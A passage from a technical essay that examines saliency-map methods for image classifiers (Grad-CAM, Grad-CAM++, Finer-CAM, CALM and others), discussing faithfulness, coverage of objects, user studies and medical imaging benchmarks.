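Here $S^c$ is the class score and $Y^c$ is its exponential, which they chose because its higher derivatives are easy to compute. To find $\alpha$, they assume that $Y^c$ is a weighted sum of the pooled feature maps, put the new weights into that equation, differentiate it twice and solve. When $g$ is positive, $\alpha$ shrinks as the total activity of the feature map grows, so patterns that cover much of the image lose some of their advantage. For the three parts in the example, the formula gives relative weights of 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer together than Grad-CAM's.

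So the reweighting can make a map fuller without changing the network, unlike the training methods that hide or erase parts of the image. But the extra brightness may be inaccurate. In the toy network with the invented bird, the body and tail contribute 35 per cent of the class score, and Grad-CAM gives them exactly that share of the map. The Grad-CAM++ formula gives the head and feather detectors almost equal totals, which raises the share of the body and tail to 43 per cent. The example shows only that a fuller map can be less accurate. Deeper networks have no exact division of the score to check a map against, and Grad-CAM++ may well do better there.

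Some of Grad-CAM++'s gain over Grad-CAM also comes from the brightness of its maps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared both methods' maps with human-drawn boxes on Pascal VOC. The average IoU was 0.34 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM when they counted every pixel with a score above zero, 0.38 and 0.28 with a threshold at a quarter of the peak, and 0.28 and 0.16 at half the peak. This fits Choe and colleagues' finding that a map's apparent gaps depend heavily on the threshold.

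Chattopadhyay and colleagues offer a small user study as evidence for the premise about trust. They made Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for 250 ImageNet photographs from five classes and showed them, with the class name, to 13 people who knew nothing about deep learning. The participants didn't know which method had produced which map, and could answer "same" if the two looked alike. Each photograph was worth one point, split according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and "same" received 84.23.

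About two thirds of the votes that favoured either map therefore went to Grad-CAM++. Chattopadhyay and colleagues read this as evidence of greater trust in the classifier, but they had asked participants to choose the map that best described the object in the image. A person could answer that question without thinking about the classifier, and a neat hand-drawn outline would probably have beaten both maps. The study measured preference and did not test whether anyone understood the classifier better, and nobody had to rely on the classifier's answers. The five classes were also among those the network recognised best, so participants had little chance to trust it wrongly.

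The premise that more trust means a better explanation is even weaker, since trust is only desirable when the classifier deserves it. The doctor-and-nurse maps of Selvaraju and colleagues were valuable because they gave people a reason to trust the network less. Besides appealing to trust, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report faithfulness tests that mask parts of the image. But those tests are separate evidence for Grad-CAM++ and would support it even if users disliked its maps.

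### Whether maps help people predict a classifier

A more demanding test of an explanation is whether people who have seen it can predict the classifier's answers for new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, then guessed its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Some participants also saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the test because a map might give away the answer. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, which did not depend on the classifier.

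The experiment used three pairs of classes. One classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another separated two families of leaves that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third was a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal pairs, half the examples were ones the classifier got wrong, so participants could not succeed just by recognizing the animals.

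Colin and colleagues define a method's utility as the accuracy of people who studied its maps divided by the accuracy of people who studied without maps, combined over the three rounds. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over having no maps.

| Maps shown during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
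| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had studied its maps correctly predicted 84.1 per cent of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9 per cent for people without maps. The classifier relied on the background, so a map that covered the whole animal would have misled people.

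No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps showed people where to look but not what mattered there. Someone who learns that a network uses the ears still doesn't know whether it responds to their length, width or pointed tips. In support, they found that the two classes' highlighted regions looked most alike in the tasks where maps helped least. If they are right, extending the map over the rest of the fox would not supply that information.

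The experiment didn't compare fuller with sparser maps of the same classifier or include Grad-CAM++, so it cannot show that partial maps are better. Its results also don't support judging maps by faithfulness alone. Colin and colleagues scored each method with the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Methods that did better on this test were no more useful to people and, if anything, were slightly less useful.

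A defender of plausibility could reply that an explanation has to be understandable before it can help. Colin and colleagues agree that a perfectly faithful account, such as a list of all the network's parameters, would be useless to a person. But a map can be easy to understand without covering the object. On the husky task, the most useful maps tended to be the simplest, as measured by how well the image files compressed, and a simple map can mark a patch of snow instead of the animal.

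### All the evidence for a label

A different case for fuller maps starts from what the user has to do. A doctor looking at a scan may care less about how a program reached its answer than about missing a sign of disease. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, argue that in medicine a map should indicate every part of the image that can influence the diagnosis. Their argument can be put like this:

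1. Someone who acts on a label needs to see every region that could support it.
2. A map of one classifier leaves out the regions that this classifier ignores.
3. A map that removes the evidence for many classifiers marks all of those regions.

Such a user therefore needs a map that does not depend on one classifier. The argument that this map should cover the whole object also assumes that the useful regions together make up the object.

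Żołna and colleagues illustrate premise 2 with a dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy, another uses only the right, and they are equally accurate. A map of either classifier therefore marks only half of the available evidence. This is hard to dispute, but a map of a particular classifier is supposed to show the evidence that classifier uses, so marking both copies would misrepresent either one.

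Their solution is to train a separate network that takes an image $x$ and produces a mask $m(x)$, with values near 1 for pixels that help classification and near 0 for the rest. They look for the mask network that maximises the average of a quality score $Q$ over possible classifiers $f$:

$$m=\arg\max_{m'}\ \mathbb{E}_f\big[Q(m',f)\big],\qquad Q(m,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\Big[\mathcal{H}\big(f((1-m(x_n))\odot x_n)\big)-\lambda\lVert m(x_n)\rVert_1\Big].$$

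$(1-m(x_n))\odot x_n$ is the image with the marked pixels removed. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes, so the mask scores well by removing whatever the classifier could use to recognise the image. The last term penalises large masks, since the mask could otherwise remove everything. The average gives more weight to classifiers that still do well on the masked images.

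Nobody can compute an average over all possible classifiers, so the training alternates between two steps. In one, the classifier learns to recognise both complete images and images with the marked pixels removed. In the other, the mask network learns to confuse a stored version of the classifier, using the newest version half the time and an older one otherwise. If the mask first removes only the head of the invented bird, the classifier learns to recognise birds by their bodies, and the mask has to grow to cover the body as well.

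The resulting boxes failed to reach an IoU of 0.5 in 36.1 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 53.5 per cent for the same design trained against one fixed classifier. The error was 36.7 per cent for the best earlier method trained without human-drawn boxes and 34.3 per cent for a network trained with them.

Other experiments in the paper help to explain the gain. Keeping only the latest classifier gave an error of 36.5 per cent, so continual retraining seems to matter much more than keeping a variety of classifiers. Much of the gain also came from letting the classifier and the mask network share their early layers. Without sharing, the error was 46.8 per cent with changing classifiers and 55.5 per cent with a fixed one.

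Żołna and colleagues also tested the masks on classifiers not used in training: twenty newly trained copies of one network and seventeen other convolutional networks. All of them did better on images showing only the marked region when the mask came from the new method rather than the fixed-classifier version. When the researchers removed the marked pixels and filled the holes from the surroundings, the fixed-classifier masks became much less effective at confusing the networks, but the new masks did not. This is good evidence that the new masks remove information that many networks can use.

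The masks of Żołna and colleagues do not necessarily mark *all* the evidence. Żołna and colleagues set the size penalty $\lambda$ so that the masks covered about half of the pixels on average, though the size varied from image to image. With a smaller penalty, a mask could also include weaker clues in the background. In the duck example of Choe and colleagues, water was better evidence for the label than the duck's feet, so a mask that added evidence in order of strength would include the water before it covered the whole duck. Marking all the evidence is therefore different from marking the whole object whenever useful evidence lies outside the object or parts of the object carry little evidence.

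Once trained, the mask network needs only the image, not a classifier or a class name, so its map would not change if someone replaced the classifier in use with one that relied on the background. When Żołna and colleagues trained the system on half of the ImageNet classes, its error on the unseen classes was between 39.5 and 43.1 per cent, close to its error on the classes it had seen. The maps describe what is in the picture, and the training labels determine which kinds of thing count. Żołna and colleagues accept that classifier-dependent maps are useful for analysing a specific network, so their position conflicts less with the demand for faithfulness than it first appears.

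### Maps against radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary saliency maps provide the complete evidence that doctors may need. It covered ten findings, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and medical devices such as tubes. Its reference outlines are now a public dataset called CheXlocalize. According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), which also uses the dataset, two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew them. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely human experts agree.

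Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods, and Grad-CAM did best overall. They compared it with the second group of radiologists on X-rays where the classifier had correctly detected the finding, so classification errors would not count against the maps. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's IoU was 26.6 per cent worse than the radiologists'. Its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4 per cent worse. They set the thresholds with Otsu's method, but reached similar conclusions when they chose thresholds to maximise IoU on separate images.

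The results behind these averages varied widely between findings. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2 per cent lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions. It was 56.1 per cent higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, perhaps because experts disagree about where such a diffuse finding ends. In the journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes.

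The classifier detected medical devices almost perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But Grad-CAM's average IoU for them was only 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. The network might recognise a tube from a short stretch of it, so that even a faithful map would have a low IoU. It might also use something else that tends to accompany devices, or Grad-CAM's map might be inaccurate. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model or the saliency method is at fault. In all of these cases, the maps are a poor tool for a doctor who wants to find every tube, but someone who wants to know how the classifier works learns much less from the low scores.

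Newer systems still locate findings less accurately than radiologists on this benchmark. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. On 520 findings from the radiologist benchmark, the Grad-CAM hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Grad-CAM may be poorly suited to the transformer, since its maps agreed little with those of LIME and SHAP. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) applies the same hit rate to multimodal language models, which must point to a finding directly. Because the location is the model's answer, comparing it with a radiologist's outline raises no question of faithfulness.

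Maps that match the lesions may help doctors. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they took about a quarter less time. The maps had an average IoU of 0.72 with the radiologists' lesion outlines. Because the radiologists always used the maps on their second reading, familiarity with the images may account for some of the improvement. The study also measured how well they found tumours, which a map could improve without explaining the classifier.

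"Every region that could support the label" is not quite the right requirement even for doctors. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found that a version of Grad-CAM that weighted all possible findings equally matched radiologists' gaze most closely. One possible reason it gives is that radiologists have to look for every abnormality, including those that turn out to be absent. A healthy patch of lung may need a careful look even though it contains no evidence for the label. Doctors may want one display that helps them search the image and another that shows what the program relied on. Żołna and colleagues give a good reason for the first, but a doctor needs the second to decide whether to believe the program.

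### Overlap as a sign of faithfulness

Someone can also value coverage only as evidence of something else. The argument for using object outlines as a stand-in, or proxy, for the pixels a classifier used has three premises:

1. An accurate classifier bases its output mainly on the labelled object.
2. A faithful map gives high scores to whatever the classifier uses.
3. When two maps differ in their overlap with the object, the difference reflects how faithful they are.

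Together these would allow a researcher to rank maps by their overlap with the object. Li and colleagues used a cautious version of this reasoning to justify the pointing game, and the reasoning is still in use. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) present an image classifier that describes each bird species by a few shared features. They checked its Grad-CAM maps on photographs from CUB, using a measure equivalent to relevance mass accuracy. Their model averaged 83.4 per cent and an ordinary network averaged 75.8 per cent. They concluded that their model's maps were more faithful, reasoning that the bird "can be considered the region of the image responsible for the classification".

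That phrase states premise 1, a claim about classifiers, not maps. Whether it is true depends on the network and the data, and experiments with altered backgrounds, described later, test it directly. Some indirect evidence already supports it. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the classifier was more confident. Chapagai and colleagues found that the convolutional network's hit rate at one hospital was 0.687 for findings it had flagged as present and 0.541 for all annotated findings, as one would expect if the network's correct answers depend on the disease itself. For the transformer, however, the hit rate was lower for flagged findings (0.151) than for all annotated findings (0.368).

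The premise about faithful maps is true almost by definition, but it is also why overlap with the object is a risky proxy. When a classifier uses the background, researchers who choose the saliency method with the highest overlap may choose the one least able to reveal the problem. Colin and colleagues reject scoring against human annotations because it assumes that the classifier relies on the same features as people do.

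Another problem is that *CHiQPM* compares maps from two different classifiers. If the ordinary network relies more on branches and sky, both sets of maps could be equally faithful, and the 7.6-point difference would reflect a difference between the networks. The proxy works better for comparing two saliency methods on one classifier, because the network's evidence is then the same for both maps.

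Norrenbrock and colleagues do not expect a perfect score, because the edge of a bird helps to define its shape and a map may reasonably spill over the outline. If a map of the invented bird marked its 40 squares and the ring of 30 background squares around them, only 57 per cent of its total score would fall on the bird. Yet that could be the right map for a network that recognises the bird by its silhouette. A higher score is therefore not automatically better. If a faithful map of some network would have 80 per cent of its score on the bird, a map with 83 per cent is no closer to the truth than one with 77.

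Even a sound version of the argument would not require a map to cover the whole object, because relevance mass accuracy does not penalise missing parts. *CHiQPM* also gives an example in which the model distinguishes two species of cowbird by a small region, a red eye. Norrenbrock and colleagues admit that, for ImageNet photographs, the maps do not always seem to highlight the region a feature responds to. Much of one feature's activity repeatedly falls on the same patch of the image.

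Medical researchers often ask experts to compare explanation maps with the expected region by eye. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays. They found that 95 per cent at least partly matched the expected region of abnormality, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All the maps came from correctly classified images, so the review could not show whether maps for misclassified images look less plausible.

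Chapagai and colleagues made that comparison on a large scale, with 303,768 decisions per model from the original hospital and hospitals at two other sites. They measured anatomical enrichment, which is the share of a map's score that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A map that spreads its score evenly over the image has a value of 1. In the invented image, with the bird in place of the chest, the head-only map and the whole-bird map would both have a value of 2.5, so this measure doesn't capture coverage either.

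A more plausible map, as measured by enrichment, did not reliably mean that a finding flagged by the classifier was really there. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, enrichment for the convolutional network separated correct flags from false alarms with a score of 0.484 at the original hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 at two hospitals in Hanoi. The network's own margin, the distance of its score from the decision threshold, did better at all three sites, scoring 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding enrichment to the classifier's confidence measures gave no useful improvement anywhere. In Hanoi it made the convolutional network's error detector worse, because more concentrated maps had been slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but were more often right in Hanoi.

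These results are strong evidence against using a map's position as a warning that an answer is wrong. They are weaker evidence against the premise that classifiers use the object, because the whole chest is very easy for a map to overlap and fewer than 3 per cent of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1. A network can also use the right shadow on a lung but mislabel it, and a faithful map of that mistake would still overlap with the radiologist's outline.

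## What makes a region discriminative

Researchers use the word "discriminative" in two senses. Selvaraju and colleagues called Grad-CAM class-discriminative because, in a photograph of a dog and a cat, its map for each label falls on the matching animal. In fine-grained classification, such as identifying bird species or dog breeds, a region is discriminative if it distinguishes one class from similar-looking ones. The red eye that Norrenbrock and colleagues' model used to tell two cowbirds apart is discriminative in this narrower sense.

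A map that covers a whole husky and leaves out the cat beside it locates the right animal, but it doesn't show why the network classified the dog as a husky rather than a malamute. A map of the features that distinguish the two breeds can show this, but it will score poorly if it is graded by how much of the dog it covers.

### One bird and three alternatives

A region can only separate a label from some other label. Since the softmax uses only the differences between scores, the ratio of two class probabilities is

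$$\frac{P_A}{P_B}=\exp(S_A-S_B).$$

If a patch of feathers adds 10 to the score of each of two bird species, it doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, though it may be the main reason both score higher than "lorry".

The toy network from earlier shows how much the choice of alternative class matters. Suppose its weights, 1 for the head detector and 0.5 for the feather detector, are for the class "goldfinch", which scores 50 on the invented image. Three other classes have their own weights. If we subtract another class's activation map from the goldfinch's, the values in the squares add up to exactly the difference between the two classes' scores.

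| Alternative | Head weight | Feather weight | Score | Goldfinch's lead | Share of the lead from the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 65% |
| Canary | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 100% |
| Siskin | 1 | 0.2 | 38 | 12 | 12.5% |

The comparison with the lorry is close to the question "why a bird?", and its map includes the body and tail. Only the five head squares matter in the comparison with the canary. In the comparison with the siskin, which has the same head pattern but different plumage, every square of the bird has the same value. All three rows use the same classifier and photograph, and each map is exact.

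Li and colleagues were right that the decisive features may be a few small patches, but this depends on where the classes being compared differ. A correct map of a fine distinction may therefore be small or cover the whole bird.

### Subtracting a similar class

In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) build this comparison into Grad-CAM. They find that on fine-grained tasks, CAM methods tend to highlight the entire object even when only a detail distinguishes it from similar classes, which is the opposite of the problem that led to Grad-CAM++. The blue grosbeak and the grandala, for example, are both blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. For one photograph of a grosbeak, Grad-CAM produced nearly identical maps for the two classes, both centred on the body. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the network's final layer, where similar species have similar weights.

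Finer-CAM replaces the class score in Grad-CAM's formula with a difference between two scores. Because differentiation is linear, the weight of each feature map becomes

$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d,$$

where $c$ is the class to explain, $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. When $\gamma$ is 0, the result is ordinary Grad-CAM. For the goldfinch and the canary, a $\gamma$ of 0.6 lowers the feather weight from 0.5 to 0.2, and a $\gamma$ of 1 removes it. A user can thus move from a map of most of the object to a map of its details without touching the classifier. By default, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average the weights over comparisons with the three most similar classes.

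In one example from the Finer-CAM paper, Grad-CAM highlights the yellow neck and chest of an Andean siskin, but the most similar species are also partly yellow. Finer-CAM highlights the wing when the alternative is a Patagonian sierra finch, the head when it is a canary, and the back when it is a bananaquit.

To test whether the regions Finer-CAM highlights matter to the network, Zhang and colleagues hid the top 5 per cent of pixels and measured how much further the probability of the correct class fell than that of the most similar class. This relative drop was 0.101 for Grad-CAM and 0.112 for Finer-CAM on the CUB bird photographs, and 0.174 and 0.192 on a collection of 525 species. The gains are modest, and the test favours Finer-CAM because the measure and the method's maps are both based on the difference between two classes. When they computed the maps using only the network's second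 choice as the comparison class, the relative drop for the 525 species rose to 0.198, but they acknowledge that this amounts to optimising the measure directly.

The comparison also raised the share of the map's score inside the bird's bounding box on CUB, from 58.2 to 62.9 per cent. Similar species often appear against similar backgrounds, so the subtraction cancels much of the background. It would not cancel a background that differs between the two species, so a beach should stay in the map if the network uses it to distinguish two gulls.

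*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also compares an image with a reference class, but it uses examples of that class instead of its score. The method is designed to find features in which the image differs from those examples. Because it does not use the classifier's decision boundary, it can work on models with no classifier attached. However, the map could mark a difference that is present in a particular classifier's features but does not affect its decision. The map therefore shows how a bird differs from a canary more directly than it shows why the network did not classify it as one.

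### A taxonomy of questions

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions along two axes. The first is the reference frame, which is pointwise if the question is about a label on its own and contrastive if it compares the label with a named alternative. The second is granularity, or whether the question is about a single class or a group of classes.

| | Single class | Group of classes |
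|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
| Contrastive | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Why a car and not a truck? |

Mixed questions are also possible, such as "why a husky and not any other dog?". Elisha and colleagues argue that users rarely want only the pointwise answer for a single class, although most saliency methods and most tests of them provide only that. They cite Miller's 2019 review of social science to support the view that people tend to explain things by contrast. Their own experiments involve no users, so they don't show which of these questions people ask when they look at a saliency map.

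They propose four measures of faithfulness. Each starts from a map drawn for the question at issue, blacks out the highest-scoring 10 per cent of pixels, then 20, and so on up to 90, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Write $f_k(x)$ for the probability of class $k$, $x_\alpha$ for the image with a share $\alpha$ blacked out, and $\Delta_k=f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)$ for the loss of probability. A bar over $\Delta$ means the average over a group $G$. In this notation, the quantities under the four curves are:

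- **Contrastive contrastivity score (CCS):** $f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)$, after removal of the pixels that favour class $B$ over class $A$.
- **Class group contrastivity (CGC):** $\tfrac12(\Delta_A-\bar\Delta_{G_A})$, after removal of what sets class $A$ apart from the rest of its group.
- **Pointwise group score (PGS):** $\bar\Delta_{G_A}$, after removal of the evidence for the whole group.
- **Contrastive group score (CGS):** $\tfrac12(\bar\Delta_{G_A}-\bar\Delta_{G_B})$, after removal of what favours one group over another.

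The groups come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and each has at least five ImageNet classes. "Car", for example, includes the sports car, minivan, jeep, limousine and ambulance. To apply ordinary saliency methods to the new questions, Elisha and colleagues changed the quantity each method explains. They used the difference between two classes' scores to contrast the classes, and the sum of the members' scores to explain a group.

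They tested ten combinations of saliency method and network family on four networks and three datasets. The results below are for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet. Higher is better in every column. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the class score the network gives when the image is masked with that map. Iterated integrated attributions (IIA) extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network.

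| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

IIA came first on all four measures for every network and dataset. Three of the four researchers had also helped devise IIA. On CDROP, an older contrastive measure, IIA came only third among the methods for convolutional networks. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, but it could equally mean that IIA's lead depends on the measure.

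Elisha and colleagues also conclude that a group of classes is easier to explain than a single class, because PGS and CGS are much higher than CCS and CGC. The columns don't support that comparison. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so their average over five or more classes cannot exceed 0.2. By the printed formulas, PGS and CGS cannot exceed 0.2 either, or 20 on a percentage scale, but the table has values of 46 and 36. They may have used sums instead of averages, or some other scale. The ranking of methods within a column could still be valid, but a difference between columns may come only from how the scores were calculated.

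The taxonomy doesn't depend on those numbers, and it shows why neither side of the coverage dispute can be right for every map. A map of why the network chose "dog" will often be broader than a map of why it chose "husky" over "malamute". Even the "dog" map need not cover the whole animal, because the network may recognise all dogs by their faces.

### CALM and the location of the cue

In 2021, Kim and colleagues built class activation latent mapping (CALM), a classifier whose maps can be added and subtracted to answer several of these questions. A CAM network adds up the evidence from all grid positions and then applies the softmax once. CALM instead predicts the class separately at each position and learns how much each position should count.

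The location of the cue for recognition is a variable $Z$. It is "latent" because the training labels don't record it. In a grid of 7 by 7, as Mucsányi and colleagues explain, $Z$ has 49 possible values. The network has two output branches. One gives $p(z\mid x)$, the probability that the cue in image $x$ is at position $z$. The other gives $p(y\mid x,z)$, the probability of class $y$ judging by position $z$. Multiplying them gives the map, and summing the map gives the prediction:

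$$p(y,z\mid x)=p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x),\qquad p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y,z\mid x).$$

A value in the map for "goldfinch" is therefore the probability that the cue is at that position and the class is goldfinch. This definition resolves Kim and colleagues' objection that nobody could put a CAM value into plain words.

An invented example with three positions and three classes shows how such maps can be used. The first column of numbers is $p(z\mid x)$, and the next three are the maps for the classes.

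| Position | $p(z\mid x)$ | Goldfinch | Canary | Lorry | Goldfinch minus canary | Goldfinch plus canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Body | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Sky | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

The network assigns "goldfinch" a probability of 62 per cent. Subtracting the canary's map from the goldfinch's leaves only the head, which explains why the network chose goldfinch over canary. Adding the two maps instead explains why it chose a bird, and includes more of the body. Adding the maps for all three classes recovers $p(z\mid x)$, in which the sky has its full probability of 0.10.

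Kim and colleagues trained the network in two ways. CALM-ML (for marginal likelihood) maximises the logarithm of $p(y\mid x)$ for the correct class. CALM-EM (for expectation-maximisation) estimates where the cue for the correct class was, holds that estimate fixed for the moment, and trains each position in proportion to it. On paper, the two should behave alike, because

$$\nabla\log\sum_z p(y,z\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x,y)\,\nabla\log p(y,z\mid x).$$

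The left side is the step CALM-ML takes. The right side is the step CALM-EM takes if the estimate comes from the current version of the network, as it did in the experiments. Yet CALM-ML and CALM-EM gave very different results, so some other detail of the training must matter, and we can't safely credit CALM-EM's successes to its objective.

### 191 pairs of birds

To test whether CALM finds the right cues, Kim and colleagues used the annotations in CUB to locate the cues that distinguish two bird species. CUB has 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as "black crown", and keypoints that mark where each part of a bird is in each photograph. For a given pair of species, they listed the attributes that only one of the two has and assigned each attribute to one of seven body parts. The fish crow and Brandt's cormorant, for example, differ in the head and the wing. The researchers then used the keypoints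 to turn those parts into a region of each photograph, and treated that region as the true location of the cue.

The test used the 191 pairs of species, out of 19,900 possible pairs, that differ in at most three parts. Of these, 31 differ in one part, 64 in two and 96 in three. For each pair, the absolute difference between the two classes' maps was scored by pixel average precision, which measures how well it ranks the pixels of the differing parts above all other pixels.

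| Method | One part | Two parts | Three parts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-EM | 30.4 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 34.3 |
| CAM | 24.1 | 28.3 | 32.2 | 29.6 |
| CALM-ML | 23.6 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.8 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 16.5 |
| Plain gradients | 10.0 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 13.9 |

CALM-EM beat CAM by 4.7 points on average. Every method scored higher when more parts differed, but those pairs weren't necessarily easier. A map that ranks pixels at random would also score higher, because its average precision is about equal to the share of the image that the target covers, and three parts usually cover more of it than one.

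### From one species to the whole bird

Kim and colleagues also tested the same methods on weakly supervised localisation. The scores below are averages over three network architectures, while the cue test used only ResNet-50. The localisation scores are comparable only with one another, because the CUB scores given earlier come from a different evaluation.

| Method | Cues, 191 pairs | Localisation, one species' map | Localisation, maps summed over all species |
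|---|---|---|---|
| CALM-EM | 34.3 | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| CAM | 29.6 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| CALM-ML | 27.3 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

When only one species' map is used, the three methods rank in exactly the opposite order on the two tests. CALM-EM is the best at finding the parts that differ between two species and the worst at finding the whole bird. This is among the most direct evidence in the literature that a map can score low on localisation and still show well what distinguishes two similar classes.

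Summing CALM-EM's maps over all 200 bird species in CUB raised its localisation score by 12.9 points, to 65.4. The species share the same body parts, but the cue for one may be its bill and for another its wing bars or tail. Each map marks only some of these parts, but the sum covers most of the bird. The sky and branches stay dim because they are poor evidence for any species. Since these species are the network's only classes, the sum equals $p(z\mid x)$.

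ImageNet, by contrast, has 1,000 classes, which include 116 kinds of dog but also furniture, vehicles and much else. For a photograph of an Afghan hound, the map for that breed alone misses part of the dog, while the sum of the maps for all dog breeds covers it closely. The sum over all 1,000 classes spills outside the dog because it gives a position full credit for being a cue to any class. A patch that helps the network to recognise sofas or fences counts as much as a patch of fur, just as the sky recovers its full 0.10 in the invented case.

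The benefit of summing therefore depends on choosing a group of classes that share parts. For ImageNet, Kim and colleagues chose each class's group by hand with the help of WordNet, which takes slightly more human guidance than image labels provide. Summing there raised CALM-EM's score only from 62.5 to 62.8 and lowered CAM's from 62.4 to 60.6. They did no summing on OpenImages, whose 100 everyday objects don't share parts. CALM-EM's single-class maps scored 62.7 on that dataset, compared with 60.0 for CAM's. CALM-EM's maps fell well behind CAM's only on the dataset whose classes all closely resemble one another.

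### What the cue test assumes

The "true" cues in the 191 pairs are inferences about birds, and the network may not use them. If two species differ in the head and the wing, a classifier might look only at the head, or at a difference in habitat that no attribute describes. A faithful map of that classifier would score badly. Using these cues is more reasonable than drawing a box around the whole bird, because they exclude the parts the two species share. But they still describe what a classifier *should* use, so Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human labels applies to them.

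The attribute labels also have limits. According to *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026), 278 of the 312 attributes belong to particular body regions, and the other 34 describe the main colour, shape and size of the whole bird. If a network separates two species by size, no single part explains the distinction. Some labels look wrong for individual photographs. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) describes a photograph of a blue bird in which a model predicted a blue forehead, back, throat, nape and crown with near certainty, while CUB records a different colour for those regions in that species. Such an error could add a part to the list of differences between two species or remove one.

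CALM is also a different classifier from the one that CAM explains, because the new output branches change what the network learns. Classification accuracy shows how much the two networks differ.

| Network | CUB | OpenImages | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (explained by CAM) | 70.6 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| CALM-EM | 71.8 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| CALM-ML | 59.6 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

The CALM-EM network produces better maps than the ordinary one. It is also slightly more accurate on CUB, but about four points less accurate on ImageNet. On both datasets, a CALM map does not explain the ordinary network's answers. The 4.7-point lead in the cue test might mean that CALM's maps are more accurate, or that the CALM network relies more on the labelled parts. *CHiQPM*'s comparison of two classifiers had the same ambiguity. This may not matter to someone who is free to choose a classifier, but it will matter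 to an auditor who has to explain an existing network.

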